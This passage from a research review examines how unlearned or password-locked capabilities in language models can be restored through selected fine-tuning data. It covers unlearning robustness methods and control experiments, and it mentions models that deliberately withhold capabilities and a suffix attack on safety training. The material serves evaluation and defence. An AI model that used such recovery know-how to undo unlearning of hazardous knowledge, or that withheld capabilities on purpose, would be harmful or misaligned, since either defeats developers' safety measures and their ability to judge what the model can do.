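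$$\nabla\ell_{\text{arithmetic}} = -(1-ga)\,(a,\,g,\,0), \qquad \nabla\ell_{\text{dates}} = -(1-gb)\,(b,\,0,\,g)$$

Let both skills have a strength of 0.8. In the original model, the gate is open ($g = 1$), and the cosine between the two gradients is 0.39. In the removed model, the gate is closed ($g = 0$), and both gradients are nonzero only for the gate, so their cosine is 1. This high similarity is correct for restoration, since training on dates would help restore arithmetic. The original model's gradients are mostly directions for improving each skill separately.

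The warm-up training in LESS complicates the choice of which model to compute gradients from, because it could fully restore a password-locked model's hidden capability before scoring begins. An experiment could therefore compare gradients computed before any warm-up with gradients computed after a very short one.

The target examples that represent the capability should vary in wording. If ten sums are worded identically, the method could select text that shares only their wording. Yoon and colleagues' results suggest that such text can still be effective, so the experiment should include both varied and uniform targets. Another option is to compute the target loss only on the final answer, so that the surrounding words don't dominate the gradient.

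Xia and colleagues suggest that LESS could select data to improve any differentiable measure, not just an ordinary loss. For a model that has learned to give wrong answers, one candidate is the difference between the log-probabilities of the right and wrong answers. This target would focus on the model's preference between them rather than on its general fluency.

LESS scores the pool once, before the final training. *Unifying Data, Memory, and Compute Efficiency in LLM training* (2026) describes an alternative called GREATS, which chooses examples within each training batch by how much a step on them should lower the validation loss. This takes account of what the model has already learned.

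Su and colleagues found that the ranking of a whole pool changed little over 40 steps of ordinary fine-tuning. Their method, which refreshes only the top candidates, still scored 4.3 points below full recomputation, about the typical variation between training runs. Rankings could go out of date faster during restoration. In the example above, opening the gate lowers the cosine between arithmetic and dates from 1 to 0.39, and in a real model this could happen within a few steps. For a pool of 10,000, it would be practical to score all the examples again after the first few updates.

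The comparison also needs many random sets. If recovery varied between runs with a standard deviation of 10 percentage points, each method would need eight runs for a 10-point difference to be twice its standard error. With the 32-point spread that Niyigaba and colleagues reported for one model, each would need about 82. The random sets should also contain roughly as many answer tokens as the selected sets, because password-locked models recovered from far fewer examples when the answers were long than when they were single letters.

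### Where selection could matter

Existing experiments suggest that selection helps little when almost any good demonstration works, and helps more when only indirect data are available. This is an inference from separate experiments, because nobody appears to have compared the two cases directly.

The password-locked coding models are an example of the first case, as is the model with a shared gate. While the gate is closed, every demonstration has the same gradient direction, so gradient similarity can't distinguish between them. Selection could still help if the pool contains few demonstrations or many poor ones, but a keyword search or a check of the answers might find the good ones just as well.

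With indirect data, the choice of examples can determine whether any of the lost capability returns. In one case from Yoon and colleagues, the form set restored names quickly and the topic set restored none. Gradient similarity favoured the form set, which someone choosing by topic would have passed over. SELECT's success with Wikipedia passages also suggests that gradients can be used to find useful examples in text that looks mostly irrelevant.

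Gradient selection depends on what is in the candidate pool. If every candidate's gradient is nearly perpendicular to the target gradient, the top candidates may rank highest because of random error in the projected gradients. In Dang and colleagues' experiment, Wikipedia text restored none of the removed knowledge, and gradient selection might not have found any useful examples in it.

Whether a method beats random selection may also depend on how it uses its scores to choose examples. Taking the highest-scoring examples did worse than random in all of Morris and colleagues' experiments and in Su and colleagues' test on school mathematics. A poor result from taking the top scores could be due to that selection rule rather than the gradients, so a direct test should include a rule that limits near-duplicates.

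### Screening training data with gradients

Gradient similarity can also identify data that a developer should leave out. Earlier work discussed in *Follow the Gradient* (Reddy, Abbas and colleagues, 2026) found that ordinary-looking examples selected by their gradients can weaken a model's safety training. Reddy and colleagues use gradients to find and remove such examples before training.

They started with Tulu 3, a public dataset of 939,343 fine-tuning examples. Using a small Qwen model, they compared each example's gradient with the gradients of 43,469 unsafe responses, removed the most similar 20% of examples, and trained other models on the rest. Their method computes gradients only in the last four blocks of the network and stores them in compressed form, which reduced the time for the whole dataset to about an hour on eight H100 GPUs.

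They tested the result with an automated attack that adds an optimized string of tokens to harmful requests. The table shows the attack's success rate against models trained on all the data, on data filtered by a language model that judged each example's content, or on data filtered by gradients. Each filter removed 20% of the examples.

| Model | All data | Filtered by content | Filtered by gradients |
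|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 1.7B | 47.7% | 47.3% | 37% |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 38% | 39% | 30% |
| Olmo 2 1B | 48% | 46% | 41% |

Gradient filtering lowered the success rate by 7 to 11 percentage points, while filtering by content made little difference. The "22%" in the paper's summary is the relative reduction for Qwen, from 47.7% to 37%. The models mostly kept their scores on tests of general knowledge, mathematics, programming and medicine. Gradients from one small model worked for three model families, so developers may not need to repeat the calculation for every model they train.

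Filtering is only a partial defence, since the attack still succeeded in at least 30% of cases. Reddy and colleagues used only one collection of unsafe responses as the target and didn't test specific harms separately. The removed data contained more failed program runs and more arithmetic word problems than the retained data, but they caution that these features may not be what weakens safety.

Gradient similarity was also inconsistent in a test on models that had become broadly harmful after training on insecure code. Reddy and colleagues compared the gradients of insecure and secure code examples with the gradients of the models' harmful answers on other subjects. A randomly chosen insecure example had a higher similarity than a randomly chosen secure one 86.5% of the time for a Mistral model, but only 60.4% of the time for a Qwen model (chance is 50%).

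The same kind of screen might protect an unlearned model from accidental recovery. Yoon and colleagues warn that a company offering fine-tuning could block data on the forgotten topic and still miss harmless-looking questions in the same form. Comparing the gradients of customers' data with those of the forget set might catch some of these questions, but it could also block legitimate data that merely share their format. Neither paper tests this use.

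## What limits the recovery?

Suppose a model scored 80% on arithmetic before a removal and 20% after it, and training on 100 selected examples brings it back to 50%. Four causes could explain the 30 points still missing:

1. The information is gone, so the weights no longer support the rest of the skill.
2. The examples don't show the capability well enough. Password-locked models that trained on a weak model's answers often stopped far below their ceiling for this reason.
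3. The selection picked the wrong examples. Influence estimates can rank candidates badly, so the pool may have contained better ones.
4. The training was too short to restore the skill, or so harsh that it damaged the model.

Only missing information is a property of the removed model. The other causes are faults in the attempt to restore it.

### Relearning compared with learning for the first time

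To tell whether information is missing from a model, we need to know how fast a model that never had it would learn it. Lee, Foote and colleagues (2025), in *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning*, trained models small enough to make this comparison. A model with 100 million weights learned English and Korean from a billion tokens of each, and one with 300 million learned addition, subtraction, multiplication and division alongside English text. For each, they also trained a reference model, leaving Korean out of the first reference's training data and multiplication and division out of the second's.

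In one unlearning experiment, a full model was trained to copy the output probabilities of a reference model that lacked the unwanted capability, which made the reference an ideal target for unlearning. A randomly initialized network was trained to copy the same outputs. Once all three models behaved almost identically, they were trained on the removed material for 500 steps. The full model regained the capability much faster than the reference learned it, while the randomly initialized network was about as slow as the reference. The difference must therefore come from what the full model's weights still contained.

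A badly chosen learning rate can also make recovery look slow. Lee and colleagues therefore repeated each relearning run at ten learning rates and compared the models by the best score that any rate had reached at each point.

Lee and colleagues then tried three practical unlearning methods: gradient difference, RMU and entropy maximization, which trains the model to give every token the same probability on forget-set text. Entropy maximization cut accuracy from 87% to 1% on multiplication and division, and from 88% to 80% on addition and subtraction. The unlearned models still relearned quickly. They then distilled each unlearned model into a randomly initialized network. The new networks relearned much more slowly, in some cases almost as slowly as the reference.

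A distilled network also inherits the faults of the model it copies. The RMU model's accuracy had fallen to 62% on addition and subtraction and was still 7% on the removed operations. The network distilled from it resisted relearning less than the other distilled networks did, but more than the RMU model itself.

The loss before relearning was a poor measure of what the model still knew. Gradient difference raised the loss on Korean text from 3.5 to 35.1. Giving equal probability to all of the roughly 256,000 tokens in the Gemma vocabulary would produce a loss of only 12.5. A model can reach a loss of 35 by recognizing Korean script and confidently predicting something else, so the high loss is not evidence that the model has lost its knowledge of Korean.

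Distillation is expensive because the fresh network trains for as many steps as the original did in pretraining. Lee and colleagues propose a cheaper version called UNDO, which damages the unlearned model's weights and then repairs them by distillation:

$$\theta_{\text{perturbed}} = (1-\alpha)\,\theta_{\text{unlearned}} + \alpha\beta N$$

Here $N$ is random noise, $\alpha$ sets how much of the old weights to discard, and $\beta$ scales the noise. With a larger $\alpha$, the model relearns more slowly but takes longer to repair. At its strongest setting, UNDO matched the filtered-data model's resistance to relearning with 60% to 80% of the compute. It needed labels for only 0.01% of the pretraining data, whereas filtering needs a label for every document.

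On Gemma-2-2B, a model with ordinary pretraining, UNDO slowed the return of hazardous knowledge but lowered the MMLU score by 4.88% on average. Other methods had a similar trade-off on this model. Lee and colleagues could distil on only 0.015% as much text as the model's pretraining had used, which they suspect was too little. When they set $\alpha$ to 0.6, as in some of the small-model experiments, MMLU stayed at 25%, which is chance.

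Better data selection probably can't do much for a model that relearns as slowly as the reference model. The selected examples would have to teach multiplication from scratch, and examples that uncover a hidden skill well may not be good for teaching a new one. A set of 100 short examples also contains only a few thousand tokens, while the arithmetic relearning runs used about 2 million.

### When damage looks like erasure

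A model can also fail to recover because the removal broke it. Xu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Unlearning Isn't Deletion*, define two outcomes by what happens after brief retraining. Let $E$ be the score on a task, and let $\theta_0$, $\theta_u$ and $\theta_r$ be the original, unlearned and retrained weights:

$$\text{reversible:}\;\; E(\theta_u) \ll E(\theta_r) \approx E(\theta_0), \qquad \text{irreversible:}\;\; E(\theta_u) \approx E(\theta_r) \ll E(\theta_0)$$

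For an erasure to count as targeted, they also require performance on retained and unrelated data to stay near its original level. Otherwise, the irreversible loss is a general collapse in performance.

The experiment used Yi-6B, a 6-billion-parameter model, with 100 successive requests to forget scientific abstracts and code. The table shows token accuracy at two unlearning rates, the higher six times the lower. Before unlearning, the model scored 78.9% on the forget set and 65.5% on the retain set.

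| Unlearning method and rate | Forget set, unlearned | Forget set, retrained | Retain set, unlearned | Retain set, retrained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient ascent, low | 9.1% | 80.0% | 6.2% | 65.0% |
| Gradient ascent, high | 0.0% | 2.1% | 0.0% | 1.8% |
| Random labels, low | 0.1% | 80.8% | 0.4% | 65.3% |
| Random labels, high | 0.0% | 4.3% | 0.0% | 2.8% |
| NPO, high | 37.8% | 57.0% | 37.9% | 45.6% |

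The two models trained on random labels had almost the same accuracy after unlearning, 0.1% and 0.0%. One then recovered completely and the other hardly at all, so accuracy after unlearning couldn't have predicted which would recover.

Neither failed recovery counts as a successful erasure by Xu and colleagues' definition, because the retained material didn't come back either. A model that can no longer predict ordinary text may need far more repair than brief retraining provides. Its weights could still contain some of the forgotten material, as those of Ataee and Triantafillou's collapsed Zephyr model did. Two of the full recoveries exceed the original 78.9%, so the retraining probably taught the model some of the text from scratch.

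Xu and colleagues compared the main directions of variation in each layer's activations before and after unlearning, to find a better warning sign. These directions stayed similar when forgetting was reversible and shifted substantially when it was not. The comparison can identify a badly damaged model before retraining, but it doesn't distinguish damage from erasure, because either could change the activations.

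### Did the removal change the right weights?

Some removals are easy to reverse because they disrupt something that many facts share. *Unlearning Needs to be More Selective [Progress Report]*, a forum post on unlearning experiments, reports that unlearning "Paris is the capital of France" also unlearned "Rome is the capital of Italy" about 75% as strongly. The post attributes this to the model mostly losing its understanding of the word "capital" in that context. Training on the Italy fact could then bring back the France fact, because it repairs the understanding that both facts rely on.

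Chen and colleagues turn this idea into a measurement. They call a weight forget-critical if its input is more active on the forget set than on the retain set, and retain-critical in the opposite case. Let $x_j^f$ and $x_j^r$ be the sizes of the activation at input $j$ on the two sets. Each weight $W_{ij}$ gets two importance scores:

$$F_{ij} = |W_{ij}|\,\frac{x_j^{f}}{x_j^{r}+\epsilon}, \qquad R_{ij} = |W_{ij}|\,\frac{x_j^{r}}{x_j^{f}+\epsilon}$$

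where $\epsilon$ prevents division by zero. If $D$ contains the squared change that unlearning made to each weight, the forget-retain alignment gap is

$$\text{FRAG} = \cos(F, D) - \cos(R, D)$$

For example, two weights of size 1 might have input activations of 2 and 0.5 on the forget set, and 0.5 and 2 on the retain set. Then $F$ is (4, 0.25) and $R$ is (0.25, 4). The gap is 0.94 for an update that changes only the first weight, and zero for an update of any size that changes both equally.

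Chen and colleagues compared this gap with how much extraction strength rose when they retrained unlearned models on the forget and retain sets together. Across 30 models that had kept their other abilities, the rank correlation was −0.78, so a larger gap went with less recovery. The correlation for the total distance the weights had moved was only −0.36. When they left out the models made with their own method, which deletes forget-critical weights, the correlations were −0.74 for the gap and −0.10 for the distance.

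The gap mainly separates methods that delete selected weights from methods that adjust nearly all of them. Among the latter, the gap can fail completely to predict recovery. For Llama-3.2-1B, averaged over three forget-set sizes, both the gap and the recovery increased in the order NPO, gradient ascent, gradient difference, RMU, though the theory predicts that recovery falls as the gap grows. These gaps were all tiny, so their order may be noise, and Chen and colleagues acknowledge that the measure ranks such methods only coarsely. A tester would therefore learn little from the gap about a model unlearned by one of the usual methods.

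Deleting the right weights did limit recovery. After retraining on both sets, extraction strength in the 1-billion-weight model rose by 0.10 with Chen and colleagues' method and by 0.64 with RMU. But the deletions also did more damage to the model's other abilities. On Qwen2.5-14B, the score on hazardous computer-security questions after retraining on the retain set was about 42% with a stronger version of the method and 55% with RMU. The stronger version had lowered the MMLU score from 79% to 67% before retraining.

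### Changes that are slow to reverse

*Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks* divides a model's activations into principal components, the independent directions along which they vary. A few dominant components account for most of the variation, and many minor components account for the rest.

Let $h_o$, $h_u$ and $h_r$ be the activations in the original, unlearned and retrained models, and let $v_k$ be the direction of component $k$. The paper defines

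$$\text{change ratio}_k = \frac{|\langle h_u - h_o,\, v_k\rangle|}{\sum_j |\langle h_u - h_o,\, v_j\rangle|}, \qquad \text{recovery ratio}_k = \frac{\langle h_u - h_r,\, v_k\rangle}{\langle h_u - h_o,\, v_k\rangle}$$

The change ratio is a component's share of the total change caused by unlearning. The recovery ratio is the share of that component's change that retraining reversed. If unlearning moves an activation from 5 to 1 along some component and retraining brings it back to 4.6, the recovery ratio is 0.9.

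In Llama-3.1-8B, gradient ascent mostly changed the dominant components, and retraining often reversed over 90% of the change in them. The minor components changed little and recovered less. A simplified theory in the paper predicts a recovery ratio of roughly

$$1 - e^{-c\,\sigma_k^2\,T}$$

after $T$ retraining steps, where $\sigma_k^2$ is the variance along the component and $c$ a constant. By the time a dominant component has recovered by 99%, a component with a hundredth of its variance has recovered by less than 5%.

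MCU therefore removes the dominant components from the activations before computing the unlearning loss, so that unlearning works mainly on the minor ones. CIR, an earlier technique, removes dominant components from the gradients instead. The table shows results from the T and V test on the Years facts. The original model scored 68.4% on the dates and 65.1% on MMLU.

| Method | Dates, unlearned | Dates, retrained | Share of the lost gap recovered | MMLU, unlearned |
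|---|---|---|---|---|
| RMU | 33.0% | 64.3% | 88% | 56.8% |
| RMU with MCU | 30.8% | 54.9% | 64% | 52.0% |
| RMU with CIR | 30.7% | 37.4% | 18% | 57.1% |
| RMU with both | 31.7% | 33.7% | 5% | 57.2% |

CIR accounts for most of the improvement. Adding MCU lowered the final score by another 3.7 points, which is about one standard error if the test used 157 dates, as Deeb and Roger's did.

A comparison on computer-security questions also supports the focus on dominant components. With CIR in place, the researchers removed the top 32 components, the next 32, or 32 random directions. Accuracy after retraining was 31.6%, 36.9% and 37.6% respectively, with almost no difference in MMLU. The gains during retraining differed more, at 5.7, 17.4 and 17.7 points, but the last two models had started below 20%, which is worse than chance, so part of their gain was only a return to chance-level accuracy.

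A capability that recovers slowly may not have been erased. By the formula above, a component with a hundredth of the variance recovers just as fully if retraining lasts a hundred times as long. But the paper also argues that the training signal along minor components averages out across examples, in which case longer training wouldn't help. A commenter on the forum post asked how much of the apparent resistance in its results came from too little relearning. Recovery curves that have levelled off would be better evidence than a score at a fixed number of steps.

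### The order of earlier training

The same unlearning method can also have different effects on two models that learned the same material in a different order. Yu, He and colleagues (2025), in *On the Impossibility of Retrain Equivalence in Machine Unlearning*, prove this for linear regression with more weights than data. They train one model on dataset A and then B, and another on B and then A. The two end up with slightly different weights. Both then go through gradient ascent on the same forget set, and after $t$ steps the difference between their weights is

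$$\Delta\theta_t = (I + M)^t\,\Delta\theta_0, \qquad M = \frac{2\eta}{k}\,X^{\top}X$$

where $X$ contains the $k$ forget-set inputs and $\eta$ is the step size. Along any direction that the forget set uses, each step multiplies the difference by a number greater than 1. If that number is 1.1, the difference grows 117-fold in 50 steps. The two models' predictions therefore move apart exponentially, and they can't both end up matching the same never-trained reference.

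The proof covers only methods that use gradients from the forget set alone, which excludes gradient difference and RMU because they also use retained data. Language models are also far from linear. Yu and colleagues therefore tested five Llama and Qwen models. They fine-tuned each in four stages: general instructions, invented authors, school mathematics and polite refusals. They placed the refusal stage first, second, third or last, kept the other stages in the same order, and then unlearned the refusals the same way each time.

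For Llama-3.1-8B with gradient ascent, the average log-probability of the refusals fell by 14.9 when the model had learned them first and by only 2.9 when it had learned them last. The fall was smallest for refusals learned last in 13 of the 15 combinations of model and unlearning method. Yu and colleagues call this a recency effect. Differences in the models' predictions before unlearning don't fully explain it, because some pairs of models with nearly identical predictions also diverged.

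The order of training also affected how widely the forgetting spread. In a smaller experiment, Llama-3.2-3B learned two wordings of the same kind of answer, plus a contrasting answer, in six different orders. Gradient ascent on one wording also suppressed the other in two of the six orders. In the remaining four, only the wording used for unlearning became improbable.

Yu and colleagues didn't retrain these models, so they have no direct evidence about recovery. But the same small training set will probably restore more in a model that has lost a single wording than in one that has lost the content behind it. A recovery rate measured on one model may therefore not hold for another with a different training history, even with the same unlearning method and settings.

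Tests on invented facts are especially vulnerable to this problem. Researchers usually teach the facts in a final round of fine-tuning and unlearn them immediately afterwards, which corresponds to the last position in Yu and colleagues' experiment. Models learn pretrained facts much earlier, with many stages of training afterwards. This difference could contribute to the contrast Deeb and Roger found between birthdays and pretrained facts, although nobody has tested this.

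### Four control runs

A tester can separate many of these causes by running the same training on different models and datasets. Return to the model that scored 80% on arithmetic before removal and 20% after it, and suppose that a never-trained reference scores 15%. The tester makes four runs with the same number of examples and the same settings:

- **Run A** trains the removed model on the selected set.
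- **Run B** trains the removed model on a random set of equal size.
- **Run C** trains the original model on the selected set.
- **Run D** trains the never-trained reference on the selected set.

These invented results show what each cause would look like:

| A: removed, selected | B: removed, random | C: original, selected | D: reference, selected | Most likely explanation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
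| 76% | 48% | 80% | 27% | The skill was hidden, and selection helped |
| 28% | 26% | 80% | 27% | The information is gone |
| 50% | 47% | 52% | 26% | The examples are poor |
| 31% | 62% | 79% | 18% | The selection picked the wrong examples |
| 21% | 20% | 80% | 15% | Training was too short |
| 9% | 10% | 41% | 6% | Training was too damaging |

When the information is gone, the reference, which never had the skill, still improves from 15% to 27% with training. The model with the skill removed ends up no better than the reference. If training was too short, the reference doesn't improve either, and the result is inconclusive. This check works for a skill the reference can begin to learn from the selected set. For unrelated facts, the reference can't improve on held-out questions however long it trains, so the tester should check whether the model has at least learned its training examples.

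Training on poor examples moves the original model and the model with the capability removed towards the same score. The original falls from 80% to 52% because it learns to imitate the mistakes in the examples, while the other model rises to 50%. The remedy is to replace the examples. If the training itself damages the models, every model's score falls, and scores on unrelated tests should fall too. In that case, the remedy is a smaller learning rate or fewer steps.

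A random set that beats the selected one is the clearest sign of bad selection. The removed model reached 62% in run B, so its weights must support much more of the skill than run A brought out, unless the random set happened to teach the skill. Also running the reference on the random set would show whether it did.

The runs can be combined into a single number, the share of the difference between the reference and the original that the removed model has regained after the same training:

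$$\frac{A - D}{C - D}$$

In the first row this ratio is 49/53, or 92%. It is 2% when the information is gone. With poor examples it is again 92%, because the model with the capability removed does almost as well as the original could with the same data. The usual measure, the share of the lost gap that is recovered, would be only 50% in that row, wrongly suggesting that half the loss was permanent. A low ratio is harder to interpret, because it is also low, at 9%, in both rows where the training itself was at fault.

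The second row is also weaker evidence than it looks. The pool may contain no examples that would bring out the skill, in which case both sets fail for the same reason. Examples can also be correct but too uninformative to help the removed model, while leaving the original at 80%. Training on a few carefully written demonstrations instead of the selected set would test both possibilities. *Towards Robust Model Organisms for Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (Finke, Bhatnagar and colleagues, 2026) also reports that models can learn to keep withholding a capability after some kinds of further training.

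With 200 test questions, an accuracy near 50% has a standard error of about 3.5 points, so two runs need to differ by about 10 points to be clearly distinguishable. Variation between training runs adds more uncertainty, so run B needs to be repeated with several random sets.

Run D is the hardest to arrange because it needs a model that never saw the material. For independent facts like those in the T and V test, a tester can mostly replace the run with the chance score, but this doesn't work for arithmetic or coding. A small model trained on filtered data, like the one Lee and colleagues used for multiplication, would be affordable, but it may learn from 100 examples at a very different rate from the large model under test.
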